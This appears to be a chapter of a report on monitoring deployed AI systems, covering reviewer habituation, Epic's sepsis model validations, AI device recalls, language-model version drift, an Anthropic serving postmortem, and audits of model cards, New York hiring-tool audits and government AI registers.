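Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents tire users with a stream of approval requests and give them less practice at the work itself. Experienced developers also adopt shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train new models on users' feedback, careless approvals could shape the next version of the agent.

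The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes that people who work with AI should practise without it regularly, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. It offers no data on whether this works in offices or hospitals. Practice sessions would at least show whether employees can still do the task themselves, which can't be judged from their approvals of the AI's work. A clinician who uses an AI scribe could write a few notes a month from scratch, though this would take up some of the time the scribe saves.

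### Reading approval rates, times and overrides

Review times are most informative when they are too short for the reviewer to have read the case. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims for treatments that were not on an approved list for the diagnosis, and doctors signed off on the denials in batches.

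Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it reviewed claims only after patients had received treatment. Both points matter in judging the harm, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. The case also shows that a high rate of agreement between an insurer's doctors and its software does not mean the process is generous to patients, because the doctors may be agreeing to deny claims.

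A longer time proves much less. A reviewer may leave a case open while she answers the telephone, or spend five minutes correcting the layout of a letter without checking the claimant's income. A fall from five minutes to three could mean that she has become careless, that she has become more skilled, or that the cases have become easier. Changes in the other common measures are just as ambiguous:

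| Change in the log | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate rises | The AI makes fewer errors | Reviewers miss more errors | Independent checks of approved cases |
| Time per case falls | Reviewers gain skill | Reviewers skim | Error rates for fast and slow reviews |
| Override rate falls | The AI gives better advice | Staff fear having to justify a rejection | Outcomes, and interviews with staff |
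| Override rate rises | Reviewers catch more errors | Reviewers replace sound advice with their own biases | Independent checks of overridden cases |
| Edits become rarer | Drafts improve | Reviewers stop correcting them | Comparison with the source material |

An override rate is hard to interpret because overriding the AI is not always right, as Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment showed. Edits are also hard to interpret, because someone can improve the wording of a letter and leave a false statement in place. Anthropic gave outside researchers access to aggregated data on about 250,000 conversations, and a Stanford group found that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim, but varied in how well they understood it.

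*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of evidence before accepting a claim that people control an agent through approvals, including how long reviews take, how often reviewers edit or reject actions, whether they could see an action's consequences, and the quality of a sample of reviews. It also recommends testing for habituation with harmless seeded errors, which the system blocks before they take effect.

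Rechecking a sample of reviews is the most direct way to get the missing measure of quality, provided that the second reviewer works from the original evidence and does not know the first reviewer's decision. The sample should include both approvals and overrides. If a benefits office rechecked 200 approved letters and found that four had serious errors, it would estimate an error rate of 2% among approved letters, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. At five minutes a letter, the recheck would take about 17 hours. The office could then report an error rate alongside its approval rate, though the error rate would apply only to the version of the system that produced those letters.

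## Measurements of systems after approval

To learn whether a system has got worse since approval, someone has to measure it again in the same way and compare the results. Researchers have done this for a few hospital models and language models. Recall databases cover many more products, though in much less detail.

### How a score can change

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to predict which applicants qualify for a hardship payment. Input drift would occur if more self-employed people applied, with irregular incomes that were rare in the model's earlier data. The relation between inputs and correct answers would change if the government altered how it counts irregular income, because the same application might qualify in March but not in April. The supplier could also change the predictions by updating the model without telling the office.

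The office could look for some of these changes before it knew whether any predictions were right:

| Change | Early check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift | Compare new applications with those used in testing | Whether the model handles the new ones worse |
| Changed relation between inputs and answers | Follow changes in the rules, since applications and predictions may look the same | How many predictions are now wrong |
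| Silent update | Rerun a stored set of cases and compare the answers | How the model does on cases unlike the stored ones |

Overall accuracy can hide any of these changes. Suppose the office decides 10,000 applications a quarter, and the model's accuracy develops like this:

| Applicants | At approval | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed (1,000) | 90%, or 900 correct | 72%, or 720 correct |
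| Everyone else (9,000) | 90%, or 8,100 correct | 92%, or 8,280 correct |
| All (10,000) | 90%, or 9,000 correct | 90%, or 9,000 correct |

Wrong predictions about self-employed people have almost tripled, from 100 to 280, while the overall score has not changed. If the office rechecked 200 random cases each quarter, it would find about 20 errors both before and after this increase. Only about 20 of those cases would concern self-employed people, and the errors among them would rise from two to five or six. The office would notice the increase only if it recorded who was self-employed and counted their errors separately.

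### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known measurements of a deployed medical model are of one that predicts sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

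The model's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Much of the gap between Epic's figure and the Michigan researchers' result came from how each side defined sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic used billing codes and treated sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and discarded alerts that came after a clinician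 had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

This study measured the model over a single period, so it could not show whether the model had deteriorated or had never worked well at Michigan. People sometimes cite it as an example of drift, but it is better evidence that a hospital should test a supplier's claims on its own patients.

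Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for the original model ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies covering 922,754 cases and reports an AUC of 0.65. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The model might therefore become less accurate at a hospital that opened a cancer centre, although a comparison between hospitals cannot prove this.

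Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions at four US health systems over 227,091 patient encounters. The new version sent the alerts while the old one calculated scores in the background. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the old version had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% of those flagged by the new one.

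Running both versions on the same patients is a good way to measure an update, because a change in the patients cannot explain the difference. However, each health system had tuned the new version on its own past records, so the study cannot show how well it works without tuning. The alerts may also have influenced the results. The researchers counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert could prompt a clinician to do both. Some patients could therefore have been counted as having sepsis partly because the new version flagged them. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

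The study also found that the score threshold that caught 60% of cases differed by site. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had used Emory's threshold. The evaluation also left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because these patients met the criteria within their first hour, before a blood count was available, when the model gives no reliable score.

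The first large multi-site test of the new version appeared about four years after Epic released it. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were already using the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the original, and the problem for their patients may be that the model has not changed.

### How many hospitals test their tools

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records, according to survey results from ONC, the federal office for health information technology. Of these hospitals, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, 74% had evaluated at least some for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some after launch. Fewer had done so for all or most of their models, with 71% for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% after launch.

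Very few hospitals said they did no monitoring, but 18% said they didn't know whether anyone was checking their models. The survey usually went to the chief information officer, the person expected to know most about a hospital's technology. About half of hospitals did not respond. The survey also did not measure the quality of the checks, so a hospital that checked one model once could count as monitoring.

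An earlier study in *Health Affairs*, which used a stricter standard, found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to run these tests. Patients at a small independent hospital may therefore depend on a supplier's figures from elsewhere. Such figures proved a poor guide to the performance of Epic's sepsis model.

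### Recalls and adverse-event reports

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), typically about 15 months after authorisation. The researchers also searched the FDA's adverse event database and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by product and company name and may have missed some entries, but the result suggests that public reporting systems often give no warning of a recall.

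*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% began within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Problems in the first year suggest that faults were already present at launch and that a better launch review might have found them.

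Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. The four largest categories of cause account for 180, which leaves only two for changes made after release. That number may understate how often updates cause trouble, because manufacturers assigned the causes themselves and could have classed a faulty update as a measurement error. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so a company that broke its software in one update and repaired it in the next might not appear in the figures.

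The same limitation may help explain why Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone software. Hardware can fail in more ways, but it is also harder to fix unnoticed.

Adverse-event reports work best when a clinician can point to a particular failure, such as a pump that stopped. A model that becomes slightly worse at detecting cancer in one group of patients might never cause an event that a clinician would recognise and report. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* argues that regulators should collect information beyond traditional adverse events, because AI devices keep changing after they reach the market and users would otherwise have to spot more of the problems themselves. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse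 events for 5.2% of AI devices, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. The lower rate could mean that AI devices are safer or that their failures are harder to see.

### Comparisons of language model versions

A hospital can compare a sepsis score with what happened to the patient, but language models do so many different things that a comparison depends heavily on the choice of task. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

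Many readers of a study comparing the March and June versions of GPT-4 concluded that the model had become less capable. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputed this. The first version of the study tested whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers, but every number it used was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. When the critics tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". They thought that neither version could do the task and that only the way they guessed had changed. They distinguished capability, which a model acquires in months of expensive training, from behaviour, which developers regularly adjust with cheaper fine-tuning.

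Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-prime numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides used different numbers. The critics chose only numbers with no factor below 30, which are hard to recognise as non-prime. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 82% of non-primes are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that labelled those as non-prime and everything else as prime would score about 91%, so the March version could have reached 84% without being able to test whether a number is prime.

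The two sides agreed that a change in behaviour can matter even if no ability is lost. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With those marks removed, 70% of the June version's programs were correct, up from 52% for the earlier version. The June version would have been better for a programmer who read the answers, but it would have broken a product that ran them automatically.

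On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Between about 4% and 8% of answers must therefore have gone from right to wrong, and up to 4% from wrong to right. A customer who looked only at accuracy would have underestimated how many answers needed rechecking.

Some differences appear even without an update, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Chen and colleagues measured this on opinion questions. They found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the March and June versions, compared with 3% to 7% when they ran the same version twice. An organisation needs to make a similar comparison before it can attribute a difference to its supplier's update.

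The choice of questions also affects how much change a study finds. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a project that asked ChatGPT questions from 21 benchmarks, some every month and some every day. Chen and colleagues report that the project found mostly small shifts, below 5%. Scores on common benchmarks can stay steady even when a particular product stops working.

These models are several generations old, so the numbers are weak evidence about current ones, but the method is still useful. Shah and colleagues kept a fixed set of cases and criteria from version to version, so they could measure how much newer models improved their medical scribe.

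### Faults in serving a model

A model can also get worse even if nobody has retrained or replaced it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems that run its Claude models. On 5 August 2025, these systems began sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed its workload increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour.

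Two other faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code. The other sometimes made a model discard the most probable next word. Anthropic's engineers had introduced a workaround for a similar problem in December 2024. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but removing it exposed a deeper fault. Neither the old workaround nor the new code would have caused the problem alone.

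Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests and releases changes to a small group first, but these checks missed the faults. Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so test scores barely changed. The symptoms also differed between types of hardware, which made users' complaints look random. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which something had gone wrong.

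The company began fixing the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault started. On 12 September it announced in *Model output quality* (2025), the incident record on its public status page, that it had found the causes. It published its full explanation on 17 September.

Customers would have struggled to find the fault on their own. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, a test of 100 requests had about a 45% chance of including no misrouted requests. Customers who rented the model through Amazon had a much lower peak rate, 0.18%, so two companies using the same model could have obtained different results. Some users were also affected more than others, because once a conversation reached the wrong server, later messages tended to go there too.

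Anthropic has promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of the systems that customers use. Its account is unusually detailed, but the company investigated itself. It reports how many requests were affected but not how much worse the answers were.

### Why detection takes so long

Anthropic's users could see the error when Thai characters appeared in an English answer. In many other uses, people learn the correct answer late or never. Suppose the benefits office can learn whether an applicant qualified only by checking tax records six months later, and it checks 100 randomly chosen applicants from each month. On 1 January, an unannounced update raises the model's error rate from 10% to 15%.

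The first relevant results arrive in July. The office needs about 250 results to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a 5% risk of a false alarm, which takes until mid-September. By then the faulty version has run for eight and a half months and made about 1,400 extra wrong predictions.

If the office had not recorded the original 10% error rate, it would have to estimate that too. It would need about 540 results from before the update and 540 from after, and the delay would grow to more than eleven months. If the rise affected only self-employed applicants, who make up a tenth of the sample, collecting 250 results would take 25 months and the total delay would be about two and a half years. At five changes a year, the system would have changed about 13 more times by then.

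Some errors go undetected because nobody ever learns the correct answer. If an office wrongly refuses someone a payment, that person may not appeal, and if the office checks only the people it paid, it will never discover the mistake. Wong and colleagues had a similar problem because they could not count patients who had sepsis but never received treatment for it.

Limited access to records causes further delay. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes how much different auditors can usually see. A company's own teams can inspect the model and its training, while outside researchers and users can normally only try inputs and look at outputs. The benefits office may therefore know that more applicants are complaining but not that the model changed, while the supplier knows only about the change.

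The office can shorten the delay by not waiting for outcomes. It could store a few hundred past applications with known answers and rerun them every week, which might reveal an unannounced update within days. It could also have staff check 250 recent predictions against applicants' files, which would take about 21 hours at five minutes each. This check would work only if the files contained enough information to tell who qualified, and the stored applications would go out of date whenever the rules changed.

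### From a measured change to harm

A change in accuracy may not have harmed anyone, even if it was measured well. The original sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan, but doctors may have recognised many of those patients without it. The model also flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so it could have helped some of them despite its poor overall score. Whether it did depends on how staff responded to the alerts, which the AUC does not measure.

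A more accurate model could still do harm if its alerts distracted nurses from other patients. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to assess or silence between 21 and 35 alerts from the new version to find one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. They did not design their study to measure deaths. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that evidence about patient outcomes is scarce for AI devices generally.

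To find out whether an update helps or harms patients, a group of hospitals could switch to it on randomly chosen dates and compare patient outcomes before and after. One hospital would rarely be enough. In Wong and colleagues' four-month study at Michigan, 97 patients with sepsis died in hospital. A new version that prevented a fifth of those deaths would save about 19 patients over a similar period, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

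## Audits of model cards, filings and public registers

Few people outside an organisation can measure its AI system, so most judge it by its documents. Auditors can ask four questions about a document. For the safety case of the hospital's AI scribe, these would be:

| Question | What it means for the safety case | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | The hospital can produce one | The file |
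| Is it complete? | It has every section the rules require | The file and the rules |
| Is it accurate? | Its statements were true when someone wrote them | Test results, old recordings or access to the scribe |
| Is it current? | Its statements are still true | Knowledge of today's model, instructions and use |

An auditor can check whether documentation exists and is complete through desk research. To check whether it is accurate and up to date, the auditor has to examine the system or talk to the people who run it, and most published audits don't do this.

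### Developers' documents

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the sources of its training data. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Because the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, the drop does not mean that companies withdrew a third of what they had published. The researchers also had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, and companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. The score therefore partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering. But some information did disappear. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions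 of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index gives points for disclosure, so a company could earn them by disclosing a wrong figure. Wan and colleagues show that outsiders would have trouble finding the mistake because companies often describe their evaluations in too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its test questions, so a correctly reported score could still exaggerate what a model can do if the model had already seen the answers. The index covers companies' flagship models once a year, too seldom to show whether a document kept up with updates in between.

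Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used AI agents, as of 31 December 2025. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%), including 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%). Only four agents came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

Nearly all the agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, which have their own documentation. That documentation need not cover what can go wrong once another company connects the model to a browser or a customer database. A buyer could therefore receive a thorough model card and still have no safety information about the agent.

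An empty field in this index means the researchers found no public information, so the developer may have run tests and kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They did not test how the agents behave, so if a developer described an approval step that failed in practice, the index would still record it as described.

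Neither index measures how promptly developers publish their documents. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its usual report on a model's safety tests, and told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Customers could build on GPT-4.1 from the first day, so a hospital's AI scribe could have run on a model that had no system card. California's SB 53 would still let a developer decide that an update is too small to need a report.

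### New York's hiring audits

Legal filings should be easier to check than voluntary model cards, because a law specifies what they must contain. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year. They must post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell applicants about the tool.

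*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students, acting as job seekers, searched for these documents about five months later. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). These percentages are not compliance rates, because nobody outside the companies knew how many of the 391 had to post anything.

The law covers only tools that "substantially" assist or replace human judgment. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software to score the same kind of applicant, and only the one that gave the score more weight than any other criterion would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

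An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might also still be looking for an auditor, have put the report where applicants won't find it, or have withheld a bad result. *Null Compliance* uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can confirm that an employer has complied but can't establish that it hasn't. The share of covered employers that posted an audit would be 5% if the law covered all 391, but 45% if it covered only 40.

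Some employers stopped using AI hiring tools in response to the city's law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Their missing audits would suggest that the law changed their behaviour, but not necessarily that their hiring became fairer.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of a public employment agency, cites research by students as showing that 5% of 391 "covered employers" posted audits. The students could not establish that all 391 employers were covered.

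The law also gives employers a reason to withhold bad results. It does not forbid biased tools, but a published audit could help someone bring a discrimination case under federal law. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a federal case can cost far more. Published audits may therefore look better than withheld ones.

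### The State Comptroller's check on the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the postings of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same postings.

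The two reviews covered similar questions about the same documents, so even a judgment of completeness depends on who checks and how carefully. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. However, the 17 were potential violations, and closer review might rule some of them out.

Complaints were no better a source of information. The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Applicants also had to know that an employer used a tool before they could complain about it. The city was in much the same position as the students. The Comptroller's statement, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), reports that the department had trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits.

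The department accepted most of the recommendations. According to DLA Piper, it agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A demonstration could show how much weight recruiters give a score, which a posted audit does not.

### What the posted audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) went further than most document studies. The researchers collected every bias audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports, and checked the figures.

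The central figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% / 50% = 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but not as proof of discrimination.

That ratio can change a great deal if some applicants did not state their sex. If the example included 50 more such applicants, and all were women whom the tool rejected, it would have advanced 40 of 150 women and the ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it advanced, the ratio would be 1.2. In general, when a tool selects *s* of *n* known members of a group and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

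Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculate that 70% of the reported ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants were in one group, a deliberately extreme assumption. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

Some reports had simpler faults, such as selection rates that did not match the numbers beside them in a table. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Such an audit can include every required figure and still provide no information about the tool. The law also lets employers pool their data, and several posted what appeared to be the same results for the same vendor's product. Applicants who read these reports could not tell how much of the data came from the employer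 they were applying to.

The researchers also checked whether the audits were up to date. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law forbids using a tool more than a year after its last audit. The other 12 employers may have stopped using the tools, so this result is also hard to interpret. Some of the new reports had later dates but appeared to cover the same period as the old ones. Others replaced the earlier report at the same web address, so readers could compare the two only if they had saved the original. Because the reports lacked version numbers, it was often impossible to tell whether a change in the results came from a change in the tool.

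Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to a central public collection, keep old ones available, and give each tool a version number. This would make it much easier to check whether an audit exists and is current. It would help less with checking accuracy, because the researchers could compare the figures only with each other, not with the tools.

Even a complete, accurate and current audit can miss discrimination if the law requires the wrong figure. At Barcelona Activa, the employment agency studied in *Applied and Filtered*, women made up 51.5% of registered job seekers and 49.8% of those hired, which was not a statistically significant difference. *Applied and Filtered* argues that a New York-style audit would have found no discrimination. The study followed applicants through each stage and found five disparities, including a shortlisting ratio of 0.758 for full-time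 jobs and pay gaps within 15 of 20 sectors.

### Public registers of government AI

Registers put many documents in one place, but they depend on someone reporting each system. A state audit of how New York City governs its own AI found that agencies self-reported the tools they used and that some risk assessments were voluntary, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

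In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, of which 5%, or about 22, appeared in the public algorithm register. Many of the others were experiments, and registration was not a general legal duty. The count came from the organisations themselves, so a system that an organisation forgot would be missing from both the count and the register. Even so, the count gave the auditors a total to compare the register against, which the researchers in New York lacked.

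The UK has published a smaller set of more detailed records. Its government announced in February 2024 that departments would have to publish algorithmic transparency records for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025. Without a list of the tools that qualified, readers can't calculate what share of them had records.

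In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and that 15 of the 20 inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data. The report is one of the few official audits to check the accuracy of such records, although finding errors in an inventory is easier than testing the systems it lists.

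The federal inventories have mattered more in practice since April 2025, when a White House memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, including testing before use and an impact assessment, or stop using it. An agency's chief AI officer can reclassify a particular use as not high-impact, or waive a requirement. A shorter list of high-impact systems in a later inventory could therefore mean that agencies had stopped using risky tools or that they had reclassified them. An auditor would need the reasons for each decision to tell which.

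### Compliance checks in the release pipeline

Software teams already run automatic tests before releasing a new version of a program. Paul and Nandy add 43 compliance checks to these tests and to the system's operation after release. Each check produces a record linked to an article of the EU AI Act.

One of the two company deployments studied was a financial advice chatbot much like the paper's hypothetical one. The company rebuilt its document library every week without reassessing the chatbot. Over three rebuilds in six weeks, the rate of invented statements rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. The company's FactSheet, a document similar to a model card, stayed the same throughout.

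The framework detected the first rebuild by comparing hashes, short codes that software calculates from a file's contents. If the library's hash no longer matches the one from the last assessment, someone has changed the library, and the company's document may be out of date. The 500 questions established whether the answers had become worse, which comparing hashes cannot show.

The 43 checks vary widely in what they can establish. One confirms only that the model's developer has published a machine-readable summary of its training data. Others run attacks against the chatbot and measure how often it resists them. In a report with 43 passes, some could therefore show only that a file exists while others show that a safeguard works, and a reader would have to look at each check to tell which.

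Some pass marks also depend on the company's own documents. For resistance to attacks, Paul and Nandy calculate:

pass mark = the higher of (minimum standard) and (documented performance − tolerated decline)

If a company documented a 95% success rate, tolerated a decline of three points and had to meet a minimum of 90%, the pass mark would be 92%. If it documented only 85%, the pass mark would be the 90% minimum. Without that minimum, the company could make the test easier by claiming less. It still has some influence over the minimum and the tolerated decline, but the framework records both, so an outsider can dispute them.

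The chatbot's audit took 18 hours, instead of 72 for a manual audit, mainly because collecting evidence was faster. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures the software had flagged. Paul and Nandy warn that a pass covers only the criteria someone has encoded. For example, without a check for whether loan officers read the chatbot's sources, the pipeline would pass the chatbot even if they never read them.

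Other software checks the paperwork without examining the system itself. In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads companies' answers to compliance questionnaires and identifies gaps. On 41 answers about nine AI systems, it scored 0.831 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed gaps and false alarms. The best competing method scored 0.533.

The tool can detect when a company claims to monitor accuracy but mentions in its notes that it has done so only before release. It can also compare a stated period for keeping logs with the legal minimum of six months. But if a company claims to keep logs for a year and actually deletes them after a month, the tool will not detect it. The tool makes it easier to check whether documentation is complete and consistent, but checking whether it is accurate requires inspecting the logs.

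### A pilot of automated documentation repair

*Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a system that tries to find and repair faulty documentation as a product changes. Masoero tested it for 43 days on the help pages of a large A/B testing service, which lets users compare two versions of a web page, for example. These pages are user instructions, not compliance documents, but they go out of date for similar reasons.

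The system found gaps in the documentation mainly by comparing answers. When a customer asked for help, an AI agent drafted a reply using only the documentation, and an engineer answered separately. If the engineer's answer contained something the agent had missed, the system recorded a gap. In one case, a customer's analysis had disappeared. The agent offered explanations that fitted the documentation but were wrong. The engineer knew that maintenance had restarted a computer and that the restarted job had hit an undocumented time limit.

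A second AI agent then drafted a correction in under five minutes, and a person had to approve it. The system handled 499 requests and found 92 gaps, most of them by comparing answers to past or new requests.

Another component, the merge-time watcher, was meant to catch outdated documentation before any customer noticed. Whenever engineers merged a change to any of 18 code packages, it looked up which of 21 documents described that code and asked a language model whether any of them was now out of date.

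The watcher recorded no gaps in 43 days. Perhaps no change made a document wrong, or the language model missed the changes that did. The list linking code to documents may also have been incomplete, so that the watcher ignored changes to unlisted code. Masoero acknowledges that the pilot did not demonstrate prevention at this stage. He could have distinguished between these explanations by merging a few harmless changes that he knew would make a document wrong.

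More than 90% of the gaps concerned information that had never been documented, rather than statements that had gone out of date. This may be specific to the service, but it weakens the case for tools that only track changes. No page described the time limit, for example, so it would have stayed undocumented however quickly the watcher reacted to new code.

The system's own records may also be inaccurate. Its tracker listed all 92 gaps as fixed, most of them in one batch at the end of the pilot, but only seven had a labelled change in the documentation's history. The others may well have been fixed without a label, but an auditor with only the tracker could not verify this.

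### Would faster documents be truer?

The pilot provides some evidence that repairing documentation helps. For 35 of the gaps, the agent answered the original question again using the corrected documentation, and AI judges preferred the new answer in 25 cases. Masoero then had a person compare the answers without knowing which was which, and the result was similar. The test reused the questions that had exposed the gaps, so it does not show whether the repairs help with new ones.

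The repairs also had a good source, because the software wrote the documentation from the explanation of an engineer who had found out what was wrong. If the software had used only the old pages, it could have produced a new page just as quickly and repeated the mistake about the missing analysis. Compliance documents often lack such a source. A supplier that generates its safety case from earlier ones will have a recent document with the same errors.

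Automatic updates suit facts such as the model version, but not statements about what people do. A hospital's file may include a claim that clinicians compare every AI scribe note with what the patient said. Software could update that page each night without anyone checking whether the claim was true.

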